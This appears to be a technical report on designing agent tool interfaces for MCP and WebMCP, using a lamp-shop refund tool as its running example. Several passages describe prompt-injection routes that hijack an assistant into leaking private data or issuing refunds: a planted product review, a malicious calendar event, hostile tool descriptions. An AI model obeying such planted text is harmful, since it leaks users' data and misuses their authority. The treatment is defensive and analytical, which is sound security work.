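"Fewer tools" can therefore describe very different designs. Cloudflare's server shows an agent only two tools, but the agent can reach more than 2,500 endpoints through them.

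### What a long list costs

The first problem with showing many actions is that their definitions use tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five MCP servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The length of the definitions matters as well as their number. Slack's 11 tools use about 21,000 tokens, or 1,900 each, while GitHub's 35 use about 26,000, or 740 each.

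The second drawback is that agents choose the wrong tool or parameters. Anthropic names these as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta measured this cost against the risk of hiding the right tool. They pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. Some were close rivals, such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. For each of 120 requests, a keyword search ranked the functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from the top of the ranking. The chance of a correct choice is then

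P(correct) = P(right tool shown) × P(right tool chosen, given that it is shown)

| Tools shown | Right tool shown | Chosen when shown | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| 2.2 on average, adjusted to each request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |

The model chose better from the shorter, adjusted lists, but a fixed list of five still led to more correct choices overall, though only by about two in 120 requests. The 93.1% may also make the adjusted lists look better than they are, because they left out the right tool on some requests where the choice would have been hard. On 23 requests where the search ranked the right tool second to fifth, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time from five tools and about 48% of the time (62.3% × 76.8%) from the adjusted lists.

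Repantis and colleagues also propose a measure that corrects for luck:

bits over random = log₂(P_observed / P_random)

Here P_observed is how often the shortlist contains the right tool, and P_random is how often a random shortlist of the same length would. A shortlist of 50 of the 370 functions contained the right one 90.8% of the time, compared with 13.5% by chance, which gives about 2.7 bits. An adjusted list averaging 7.4 tools contained it 90.3% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, which gives about 5.5 bits. The measure is useful for comparing search methods, but it doesn't account for the harm caused by a missing tool, such as when a customer needs a refund and the assistant never sees the refund action.

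The number of tools may matter less than how alike they are. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models either only the functions a task needed or 128 functions, most of them from unrelated fields. With ordinary tool calls, average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with the longer list, though four models did better. Each model had only 31 tasks per condition, so 2.3 points is less than one task per model. Kate and colleagues, cited in *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025), found larger losses, from 7% to 85%, as the tool catalogue grew.

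The lamp shop may therefore have less trouble with 20 clearly different actions than with three similar ones, `refund_order`, `return_order` and `cancel_order`. It can't control what other servers add to the list, but it can avoid offering tools that are easily confused with each other.

### What a short list costs

If no listed action can do what the user wants, the agent has to give up or misuse another one. Owners of large APIs routinely accept this risk. Mastouri and colleagues compared 42 official MCP servers with the published OpenAPI files for the same services. The median server exposed 19% of its service's operations. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300.

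Servers omitted operations for authentication, permissions, settings and user accounts about 90% of the time or more, but were much more likely to include analytics. Some requests therefore fail because the owner deliberately left out the operation they need. The study counted operations, not failed requests, so it doesn't show how much useful work the missing 81% would have supported.

In the 2025 sample from Mastouri and colleagues, about 90% of the tools they matched to API operations corresponded to a single operation. "Curation" usually meant that most owners selected operations from their API and combined few of them, so the popularity of short tool lists in this sample is weak evidence for task-level actions.

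### How selective discovery works

Tool search is one form of selective discovery, in which the agent first sees short entries and loads full schemas only for the tools it might use. Suppose the lamp shop offers trade customers 200 actions. A search for "refund one item" could return:

```text
orders.refund_item     Refund one item from a paid order
orders.refund_order    Refund a whole order
refunds.get_status     Check whether a refund has been paid
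```

The model picks the first entry, receives its full definition and then writes the call. If each definition takes 250 tokens, loading all 200 takes 50,000 tokens. Searching instead takes 810: 500 for the search tool, 60 for three entries and 250 for one definition. The saving shrinks if the agent searches repeatedly, and each search adds a step.

In Anthropic's version of tool search, the developer marks tools for deferred loading. Claude starts with the search tool and any tools the developer has kept loaded. When a search returns references to matching tools, the platform expands them into full definitions. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) puts the search on a gateway server instead. Its search function converts the agent's query and every tool specification into embeddings (lists of numbers), then returns the specifications whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The agent can't call those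 tools directly, so it sends the chosen tool's name and arguments to a second gateway function, which makes the call. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes another design, MCP-Zero, in which the agent narrows its request first to a server and then to a tool.

In an example with more than 50 tools, Anthropic reports that tool search cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In its internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic was measuring its own product, though, and doesn't say how many tasks or tools the accuracy tests used.

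A search can also miss the right tool, and the agent may then conclude that the service can't do the task. In one set of tests by Repantis and colleagues, a keyword search ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, partly because names such as `reflect_notes` shared no words with requests about time dilation. Searching with embeddings instead raised this to about 60%. In a harder test, where each request came with 50 candidate tools, the right tool was in the top five for 64.7% of requests and in the top 20 for 77.3%.

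How models find tools also affects accuracy. In a side test, Patel and colleagues had models find function definitions through the file system. Average accuracy fell by 32 points when the collection grew to 128 functions, and all 14 models did worse. The gains from tool search may therefore come as much from good ranking as from the smaller context.

Better tool descriptions help both the search and the model. *Dynamic ReAct* (2025) reports a 50% improvement in retrieval accuracy from adding model-written context to the text that the search compares. Anthropic contrasts `query_db_orders`, described only as "Execute order query", with `search_customer_orders`, whose description lists the available filters and the details the tool returns.

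Anthropic expects tool search to bring little benefit when a library has fewer than ten tools, so a shop with five actions doesn't need to build it. But a customer's host may still search across all its connected servers, and the shop can't control how. The word "refund" should therefore appear in the refund action's name and description, where most kinds of search will find it.

### Servers generated from OpenAPI files

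Generating tools automatically is the quickest way to fill a large catalogue. Mastouri and colleagues built AutoMCP, which turns each operation in an OpenAPI file into a tool, and ran it on 77 real APIs. Of 2,190 sampled calls, 1,666 (76%) worked without repair.

Failures tended to affect a whole API, since calls that matched the API's file still failed when the file was wrong. None of the 151 sampled calls to the payment company Stripe worked, nor did any of the 81 to GitHub, because their files described authentication incorrectly or left it out. Other files gave an incomplete server address or omitted a required header.

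A repair program then compared each file with the service's documentation and asked a language model to confirm and correct suspected errors. This raised the share of working calls to 94.2%, and every sampled Stripe and GitHub call succeeded. But three of 19 patches were wrong, including two that inserted a placeholder address, and the repairs broke some previously working calls to three APIs.

In this test, a call works if it completes without an error. The test doesn't measure whether an agent would choose the right tool or whether the action had its intended effect. The generated lists were also long, with a median of 73 tools per API. Filtering out operations that official servers usually omit, and merging "list all" with "get one" operations, cut the median to 49. Mastouri and colleagues think that larger reductions would probably require reasoning about what users want to do, which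 the operation list alone doesn't show.

### Small operations or larger actions

Changing the interface can improve an agent without changing its model. Guo and colleagues trace the first experimental evidence for this to SWE-agent, a 2024 system that did better at fixing software after researchers redesigned the commands it used. That result doesn't show what size of action works best.

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested size more directly. It simulated services in nine fields, including smart homes, warehouses and healthcare, and gave each service four interfaces to the same code and data. Nine models small enough to run on local hardware attempted each of 81 tasks three times through every interface, for 8,748 runs in total.

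In one task, the agent has to prepare a house for the night by locking the doors, starting the cameras, checking a sensor and creating an alarm rule, among other steps. The reference solution takes eight calls with single-purpose tools, but only three when the agent has four task-level tools. It takes five calls with two tools, one for reading and one for changing things. It also takes five with a single `smart_home` tool, because the model still has to request each operation separately through an `action` input.

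| Tools in the interface | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with four tools. With one tool, more than a quarter of runs ended without a call, some with a message from the model that the task was finished. This failure would be especially awkward for a shop, because the customer would be told that a refund is on its way when the shop has no record of a request.

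The poor result for the single `smart_home` tool isn't evidence against `request_refund`, which handles the sequence of operations itself. `smart_home` only lets the model pick an operation through an argument, so the model still has to work out the sequence. The experiment also changes the number of tools and the work each one does at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. It uses simulated servers with fixed responses and models of at most 20.9 billion parameters, so the best number of tools may differ for the larger models behind many assistants.

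The best action size may vary even for one agent. In a pilot analysis, *CIPO* (2026) found that whether a small operation or a larger reusable procedure worked better depended on the agent's current state. This gives some support to offering `request_refund` as the default and a more detailed API for unusual cases.

### Code or separate calls

Patel and colleagues compared writing code with ordinary tool calls on 309 BFCL tasks. Each model had the same functions, either as JSON tools or as Python functions to call from a script. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. The average across all models was slightly lower with code (77.0% against 78.6%) because three older OpenAI models often wrote scripts that wouldn't run.

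Code had its clearest advantage on bulk work. When a task required 100 independent lookups, Claude Sonnet 5 never made them all with ordinary calls but always did with code. GPT-5.6 Sol managed all 100 either way. Code might help an accountant check a month of refunds, but it would not help a customer return one lamp.

The test is weaker evidence about sequences in which one result determines the next call, because its functions return their own inputs instead of real results. In one task, the model has to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The script calculates the circumference itself and passes that number to the second function. A model can't calculate the refund number that a shop is about to issue, so success on this test doesn't show that code would handle a real chain of dependent calls.

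*E-Bench* (2026), which uses multi-step product scenarios, found that letting models use code sharply reduced the number of MCP calls and often improved accuracy. Models always chose code for the tasks that needed the most calls without it. In Anthropic's own tests, code that calls tools raised accuracy from 25.6% to 28.5% on internal knowledge retrieval and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. These gains were smaller than those in its tests of tool search.

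### Tools or the screen

There is less evidence on human interfaces. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) compared computer-use agents working only through the screen with agents that could also call MCP tools. Most models were more accurate and needed fewer steps when they had the tools.

The comparison gave agents tools in addition to the screen, so it can't show whether an API alone would serve a shop better than a website. An agent with both can click through a page when no tool fits. This favours WebMCP's arrangement, which offers declared actions alongside the ordinary controls, at least for agents already working in a browser.

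### A fair comparison

The clearest shared finding is that loading only the relevant tool definitions saves tokens. Another is that going to an extreme is risky, whether a search shows only its top result or a service puts everything behind one tool. The results don't establish an ideal number of tools. Five worked well in one study and four in another, but five was the number of search results shown, while four was the total number of tools the service offered.

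A decisive experiment would compare agents using small operations, task-level actions, code or the ordinary website, with the same backend, tasks and permissions. Equal permissions matter because a script with a broader credential might succeed because of its extra access rather than better design.

To separate the effect of action size from that of action count, researchers could add unrelated tools to the shorter lists until all the lists were the same length. They could then replace the unrelated tools with ones similar to the original tools, and run each version with and without search. This would show whether a four-tool interface performs better because its actions do more or because the model has fewer to choose from.

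The score should depend on the final state of the service. For a refund, that means checking that the postconditions hold and that the shop paid only once, including in runs where the reply is lost. Someone who hasn't seen the interfaces should write the tasks, and some tasks should be requests that the designers of the task-level actions didn't plan for, such as refunding one lamp out of two. Otherwise the test would measure the benefit of a short list of actions but miss most of its disadvantages.

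## Whether an interface's account of itself can be trusted

Studies of tool selection usually count a choice as correct if the agent picks the tool whose description fits the request. If the description is wrong, an agent can choose correctly by this measure and still do something its user never wanted. The model can't check the description's accuracy because it never sees the code that runs.

### Four hints and what a host does with them

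Annotations are the most structured account that an MCP server gives of its tools. Since March 2025, a tool definition can include four true-or-false hints about behaviour. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog links each one to a decision that the host has to make:

| Hint | Question it answers | Default | Decision for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Whether to skip the confirmation |
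| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | Whether to show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat with the same arguments? | No | Whether to retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes | Whether to check its output for untrusted content |

A host that follows the cautious defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that can change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and may bring in text from outsiders.

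*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the hints to decide when to ask for approval. Codex may run a read-only tool without asking. Among other tools, destructive ones always need approval, and open-world ones also bring up a confirmation box. The rest follow the user's configured approval policy.

The lamp shop would find `request_refund` hard to label. The tool isn't read-only, and the limit of one refund per order makes it idempotent. It is arguably not destructive, because it only adds a refund record and a ledger entry. If the shop sets `destructiveHint` to false and regards its orders as a closed domain, a host with Codex's rules could treat an €80 payment as a routine change. None of the four hints means "serious" or "hard to reverse". A shop that wants customers to confirm refunds is better off leaving `destructiveHint`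 at its default.

Many servers don't include annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Even MCP's example server, which developers copy from, annotated only one of its 18 tools until May 2026 (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*). In March, no MCP client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in approval prompts. The closest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

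### What an untrusted flag is good for

When developers first proposed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that they would be very useful if a client could trust them, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". In the same discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

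As a compromise, the specification describes every annotation as a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. It also includes a rule against trusting annotations from untrusted servers.

The choice of defaults strengthens Hosmer's case. When a host applies them strictly, a hint can change its behaviour only by presenting a tool as safer, for example as read-only or safe to repeat. These are the claims a dishonest server would make. Setting `destructiveHint` to true changes nothing, because the host already treats the tool as destructive by default. Such a host therefore loses no protection by ignoring an unknown server's hints, although its users may have to confirm actions as harmless as looking up the shop's opening hours.

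A host can rely more on the hints when it has another reason to trust the server. A company that runs its own MCP servers behind a login can safely use their hints to decide which calls need approval. But most clients trust all installed servers equally. Once a customer has connected an assistant to the lamp shop, the assistant may accept any hints the shop provides.

### Proposals for richer metadata

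GitHub and OpenAI found gaps in the hints while using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in production. Their joint proposal, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, would label results as well as tools. According to the summary on the page for MCP's *SEP-1862* (Specification Enhancement Proposal), a result could carry flags for sensitive data, private data and malicious activity, along with a record of its source. The sensitivity markers would persist as the agent continued working.

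SEP-1862, Tool Resolution, proposes letting a client send the server the arguments it plans to use and learn which annotations apply to that call. A fixed hint has to cover the riskiest thing a tool can do, which is a problem for tools like the single `smart_home` tool in the experiment on action size, which both reads sensors and locks doors.

The March blog post listed five open proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group to review such ideas in April, put four on its initial agenda:

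| Proposal | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and Sensitivity Annotations (SEP-1913) | Draft | Draft |
| Comprehensive Tool Annotations (SEP-1984) | Draft | Draft |
| `unsafeOutputHint` (SEP-1561) | Proposal | Not on the agenda |
| `secretHint` (SEP-1560) | Proposal | Not on the agenda |
| `trustedHint` (SEP-1487) | Proposal | Not on the agenda |
| Tool Resolution (SEP-1862) | Not on the list | Draft |
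| Model Preferences for Tools (SEP-2417) | Not on the list | Draft |

None of the seven was in the specification by late November. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations in the July release, and the protocol's index of final and accepted proposals included none of them.

The next release is due on 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) says that any proposal in that release must be final by mid-January. Older proposals also need a sponsor before their next formal review, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that those outside its priority areas will wait longer. Tool hints aren't among the priorities. The roadmap has an item called "primitive annotations", but it concerns labels for a piece of content's audience and priority, and the maintainers may drop those labels if nobody finds them useful.

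The delay is partly due to disagreement about what new labels would achieve. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, said he couldn't see how an early draft of the comprehensive proposal would change a client's behavior. Users are divided too. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while companies that adopt MCP want it to have more annotations.

### Hints and contracts

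The March post suggests asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong, while a contract enforces the decision. If an annotation is valuable only when it's true, it belongs in code that controls access or runs the tool.

`idempotentHint: true` is a hint that a refund call is safe to repeat, and the shop's limit of one refund per order is the contract that makes it safe. If the hint is missing, a cautious host won't retry after a timeout, but if the limit is missing, a host that relies on the hint may cause a second refund. The shop should therefore build the limit first.

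A policy engine, a program in the host that checks each call against fixed rules, can still use hints. For example, a company could require approval for every tool marked destructive. The engine can tolerate some wrong hints if it compares them with other evidence, such as who runs the server.

### Why risk depends on the whole session

Even accurate hints describe only one tool at a time. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls some of the text it reads can trick it into finding private data and sending it out.

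Suppose a customer's assistant can read the customer's order history and other people's product reviews through the lamp shop, and can send email through a different server. The order history contains a home address, and anybody can write a review, so an attacker could post one with instructions for the assistant to email that address to a stranger. The address could leak even if every tool does exactly what its description says. The shop can't see that the assistant also has an email tool, so it can't warn about the combination.

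The Model Context Protocol post describes a real demonstration that combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. The agent could have had the code tool without MCP, but MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several servers in this way.

A commenter on Willison's newsletter proposed that once an agent has read untrusted content, the host should treat the session as tainted and either block any action that could send data out or ask a person to approve it. This works even if the model follows malicious instructions in the content, because the host applies the rule. But the host needs accurate information about which tools read private data, bring in untrusted content or send data out. If that information comes from annotations, one server that hides an outgoing data flow can defeat the rule.

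MCP's current hints are also too coarse for such a rule. `openWorldHint` covers both a tool that fetches strangers' text and one that sends messages to strangers. It also doesn't clearly fit a tool that reads reviews from the shop's own database, because outsiders wrote them.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools do something other than what their descriptions say. They treat the tool's name, schema and prose together as its description, since the model sees all three. A tool T is inconsistent if

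DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ is what the tool does for the caller, Ψ is its side effects, and ∨ means "or". The label "claim" marks what the description says, and "act" marks what the code does. The tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the description in either direction, or if the code has a side effect that the description leaves out. A description that warns of a side effect the code never produces doesn't count as an inconsistency.

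Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven types. The examples here are constructed, and all but the ambiguous one concern a lamp-shop tool that claims to look up a refund's status:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code does more than the description claims | It also returns the customer's other orders |
| Overclaimed function | The code does less | The description promises a payment date that the code never returns |
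| Misclaimed function | The code does something else | It issues a refund |
| Ambiguous function | The description is too vague to set a boundary | "Handle refunds" |
| Resource overconsumption | The code has a large undisclosed cost | It scans every order the shop has ever taken |
| State mutation | The code makes an undisclosed lasting change | It resets the order's status |
| Data leakage | The code sends sensitive data out without disclosing it | It passes the customer's address to an advertiser |

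Their program, DCIChecker, judges a tool without running it:

1. It finds each tool in the server's source code and extracts its description.
2. Starting from the function that handles a call, it collects the project's own helper functions to a depth of three layers. It also picks out sensitive operations, such as network requests and reading stored secrets.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code are consistent, and separately whether they are inconsistent.
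4. If the two answers assign different labels, a third prompt weighs the reasons for each and decides.

The paired questions address a bias in how models respond to framing. Shi and colleagues tested each question on 400 real tools, of which human reviewers judged 197 inconsistent. Asking only about consistency caught 47% of the inconsistent tools. Asking only about inconsistency caught all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The full procedure caught 97.5% with 4% false alarms, and it needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

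The 97.5% catch rate overstates how well the checker would do in ordinary use, because the test used 200 flagged tools and 200 passed ones, while the full data contains 1,907 flagged and 15,123 passed. Reviewers found five inconsistent tools among the 200 passed ones, or 2.5%. At that rate, the checker would have missed about 378 inconsistent tools in the full data. It would have correctly flagged about 1,831 (96% of 1,907), which lowers its catch rate to roughly 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only five misses, but it suggests that the study undercounts inconsistent tools.

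Shi and colleagues also built 280 inconsistent examples, 40 of each type. The checker caught 263 of them. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, catching 26 of 40. The four security scanners they tried were poor substitutes for the checker. The best, Agent Scan, flagged 50 of the 197 inconsistent real tools.

#### What they found

The main study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) as inconsistent. Another 2,170 had no usable description to check, and excluding them raises the rate to 11.2%. The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

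Functional mismatches made up 75.2% of the cases and undeclared side effects the other 24.8%. Overclaiming, one of four kinds of functional mismatch, was the most common type, at 35.4% of all cases.

If each of a user's 20 tools were an independent draw with a 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, the chance of having at least one such tool would be

1 − (1 − 0.0993)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

This overstates the risk for many users because inconsistent tools are concentrated in a small share of servers. In the sample, 183 servers (8.27%) had three or more inconsistent tools each, and together they accounted for 60.3% of all cases. Servers with several inconsistent tools also tended to repeat the same type of mistake, which Shi and colleagues think may come from shared templates and habits.

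People install whole servers, and the average server in the sample had 8.7 tools, so a user with 20 tools might have two or three servers. If 35% of servers have a problem, a user with two servers has about a 58% chance of having at least one affected server, and a user with three has about a 73% chance. The average number of inconsistent tools would still be about two in 20, but one user might have none while another has six from the same server. These estimates assume that users choose servers at random, which they don't.

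### Error, overselling and deceit

DCIChecker measures a mismatch and can't tell why it exists. The causes matter because they call for different remedies.

Some cases look like honest errors. In one, a function that fetches currency exchange rates was described as providing local weather forecasts. An agent that chose it for a weather question would get an irrelevant answer, and the server's author had nothing obvious to gain. Descriptions can also go out of date when developers change the code. In MCP's Python kit, the description may come from a comment at the top of the function, and developers who omit the comment publish a tool with no description.

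Overselling is different because a tool's author benefits if agents choose it. Shi and colleagues suspect that many overclaimed descriptions list features the developers intended to build. The most worrying examples describe safeguards that don't exist. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on a financial exchange waited for the user's explicit approval, but its code submitted the order directly. Another tool's description said it ran database queries "safely", but it ran any query and saved the changes. A host that relied on either description might leave out its own check. The lamp shop could make a milder mistake of this kind by advertising "instant refunds" when the card processor takes three days.

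A server's author can describe an ordinary function to hide a harmful one, and the harmful code may look much like a mistake. One tool in the study was described as echoing a message, but it also added a secret key from the server to its reply, which could be theft or forgotten test code.

An attacker can also write a tool description that instructs the model to misuse other tools, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. A consistency check may pass such a description because it can still be accurate about its own tool's code. Detecting the attack requires checking the description for prompt injection. For the lamp shop, this threat comes mainly from other people's servers. A hostile description elsewhere in the assistant's tool list could tell the assistant to request a refund through the shop's accurately described tool.

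### Tools that web pages describe

WebMCP has the same weakness, and its designers warn that a tool's declared intent may not match its behaviour. A page could register a tool called `save_for_later` whose callback places an order. The browser passes on the description without checking it against the callback.

In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025), who works at Microsoft, noted that an agent in a browser may have the user's identity, payment details and context from several websites before it calls any tool. Huang also warned that prompt injection can arrive through a tool's description or output, as it can with MCP.

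Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to use two warning labels, `consequentialHint` for serious actions and `untrustedContentHint` for text from outsiders. An agent can act on these labels without trusting the site because they make a host more cautious, unlike reassuring MCP hints, which make it less so. A false warning leads at most to some extra scrutiny or a confirmation, but a missing warning doesn't show that an action or text is safe.

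According to the same guidance, a read-only tool can still be sensitive. `getFavoriteProducts` changes nothing but reveals information about the user, so a site should share the tool only with sites it would trust with that information directly. A host that skips confirmations for read-only tools nevertheless treats them much as if they were harmless.

Chrome also recommends limiting descriptions to 500 characters, which leaves room for the most important side effects. The description of `request_refund` covers when to use the tool and what happens if the agent repeats the call, and it is under 200 characters long.

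Agents can protect themselves by treating everything a page supplies as untrusted. The documentation for agent-browser, a browser tool for AI agents, applies this rule to names, descriptions, schemas, annotations and results, and instructs agents not to accept a page's claim that the user has consented. The tool also wraps a page's tool information in markers that show where it came from, but according to the documentation, these don't stop prompt injection. Search Engine Journal cites Chrome as saying that agents can also encounter malicious content on pages without WebMCP, so turning off declared tools doesn't remove the threat.

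### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies test whether a description is true, while others only fix who wrote it or limit the damage if it's false:

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check at registration | The description matched what reviewers saw | Later changes to the service |
| Signed or pinned definition | Who published the text, or that it hasn't changed | Whether the text was ever true |
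| Testing | What the tool did in the cases tried | Rare cases, and servers that behave well only during tests |
| Enforcement outside the description | Certain effects can't occur, whatever the text claims | Harm within the permitted limits |

Shi and colleagues want registries to require evidence that a tool matches its description, show users the result and reject clear mismatches. This would suit open-source servers that users download and run themselves. It would suit a remote service such as the lamp shop's less well, because DCIChecker needs source code and the shop can change the code on its own machines after the review. The shop's developers can still run a similar check before each release. The 183 worst servers account for most of the known mismatches, so a registry could start with those.

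A digital signature on a definition shows who published it and reveals any alteration. With pinning, the host keeps an approved copy and rejects or flags any changed version. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that checks MCP traffic, includes message signing and detection of changed schemas. Pinning the full text would have caught the switched description in the WhatsApp demonstration. But a signed description can still be false, and a remote service can change its behaviour while the pinned text remains the same. Pinning also delays legitimate corrections until someone approves them.

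Testing compares a tool's description with what the tool does. The lamp shop can record an order's status, payments and ledger entries, call the tool described as only looking up refunds, and then check that none has changed. This would catch an accidental write that reviewers missed in the code. An outside host can't run the same test because it can't see the shop's ledger. It could call a read-only tool and look for changes through the shop's other tools, but a dishonest service controls those answers too.

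Enforcement is the only remedy that still works when a tool's description is a lie, provided that the server's owner doesn't control the enforcement. For example, a host can run a downloaded server in a sandbox without network access, so a tool that claims to convert PDFs locally can't upload them. The host can't control what a remote shop does with a customer's address once the assistant has sent it, so it can only limit what the assistant sends. The shop likewise can't remove a hostile description from another server's tool list, but its own code can ensure that any refund the assistant requests goes to the customer's original card.

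## Whether hiding internal routes protects a system

The lamp shop's code can ensure that every refund goes to the customer's original card only if every refund goes through that code. Calling the payment route directly bypasses it. Leaving the route off the tool list keeps an assistant from choosing it by mistake, but any caller who can reach the route with a valid credential can still use it. The protection gained by hiding the route therefore depends on what else keeps outside callers from using it.

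### One refund by two paths

As with many internal routes, the code above the payment route handles identity checks, business rules and record-keeping. The route also runs with the service's own credentials. The shop's single card-processor key works on every customer's payments, so the route doesn't require the identity of the customer requesting the money.

Suppose the shop also requires a manager to approve any refund above €500. If an assistant asks for the €80 on order 1042 through `request_refund`, the shop's code runs all its checks before it contacts the processor. On the direct path, the caller sends a payment number and an amount, the route attaches the shop's key, and the processor returns the money.

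| Question | `request_refund` | Payment route called directly |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the customer's own order? | Compares the order with the credential | No check |
| Has the shop already refunded it? | Looks for a refund record | No check |
| Have the 30 days run out? | Reads the date from the order | No check |
| How much should the shop pay? | Reads €80 from the order | Accepts the caller's amount |
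| Must a manager approve? | Waits if the refund is above €500 | No check |
| What do the records show afterwards? | A refund record, a new order status and a ledger entry | Nothing, and the order still says "delivered" |

If the customer asks for the same refund the next day, `request_refund` finds no record of the first and pays another €80. Unless the card processor refuses to return more than the customer paid, the shop has now refunded €160 for one lamp. The shop's limit of one refund per order depends on a record that the first payment didn't create, so a single call on the direct path can undo a guarantee that the shop gives on the public one.

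### The confused deputy

Anyone who calls the payment route acts with the shop's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write in a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

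Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't block output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there. Blocking only writes to the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Tymshare then added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs needed more than two.

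Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and permits its use. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not hand over one for the billing file without already having it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems based on lists of permissions.

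The shop's MCP server is in the same position as the compiler. It acts for a customer, whose credential covers only that customer's orders, but it also holds the processor key, which covers everyone's. The order number corresponds to the file name. If the server accepts any order number and pays refunds with the processor key, a customer can claim a refund on a stranger's lamp. The server should use the customer's authority to select the order, and the shop's authority only to refund an order that has passed that check.

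The customer's assistant is also a deputy. It holds the customer's authority but may take instructions from anyone whose text it reads. This is harder to fix than the problem in Hardy's compiler, which had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model reads the customer's request and a stranger's product review together, and Model Context Protocol warns that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from planted ones.

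Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents as well. The model could still be confused, but capabilities would limit the damage. An assistant that may refund any of the customer's orders could be tricked by a planted instruction into refunding all of them. If it may refund only order 1042, the attacker gets at most one unwanted refund, paid to the customer's own card.

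### Unlisted but callable

These are good reasons to keep agents away from internal routes, but leaving a route off a list doesn't stop anyone from calling it. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* summarizes one entry in a list of API risks from OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance. It describes attackers who figure out "hidden" administrative methods and call them directly, sometimes just by knowing the address. It advises services to deny access by default and not to rely on the client to keep ordinary users out. This advice applies to the lamp shop, whose client is a host that somebody else runs.

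The reasoning behind this advice is about fifty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sets out eight design principles, and several apply directly to the payment route.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during recovery and maintenance. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the caller's authority may have changed. The payment route violates this principle because it relies on the staff page to have already checked the caller's authority.

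Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The shop's processor key has far more privileges than a single refund needs.

Open design means that a system's security should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on an attacker's ignorance. A route's address is a poor secret because it can appear in the staff page's code, in logs and in error messages. The shop can also replace a leaked key, but changing the address means updating every program that uses it.

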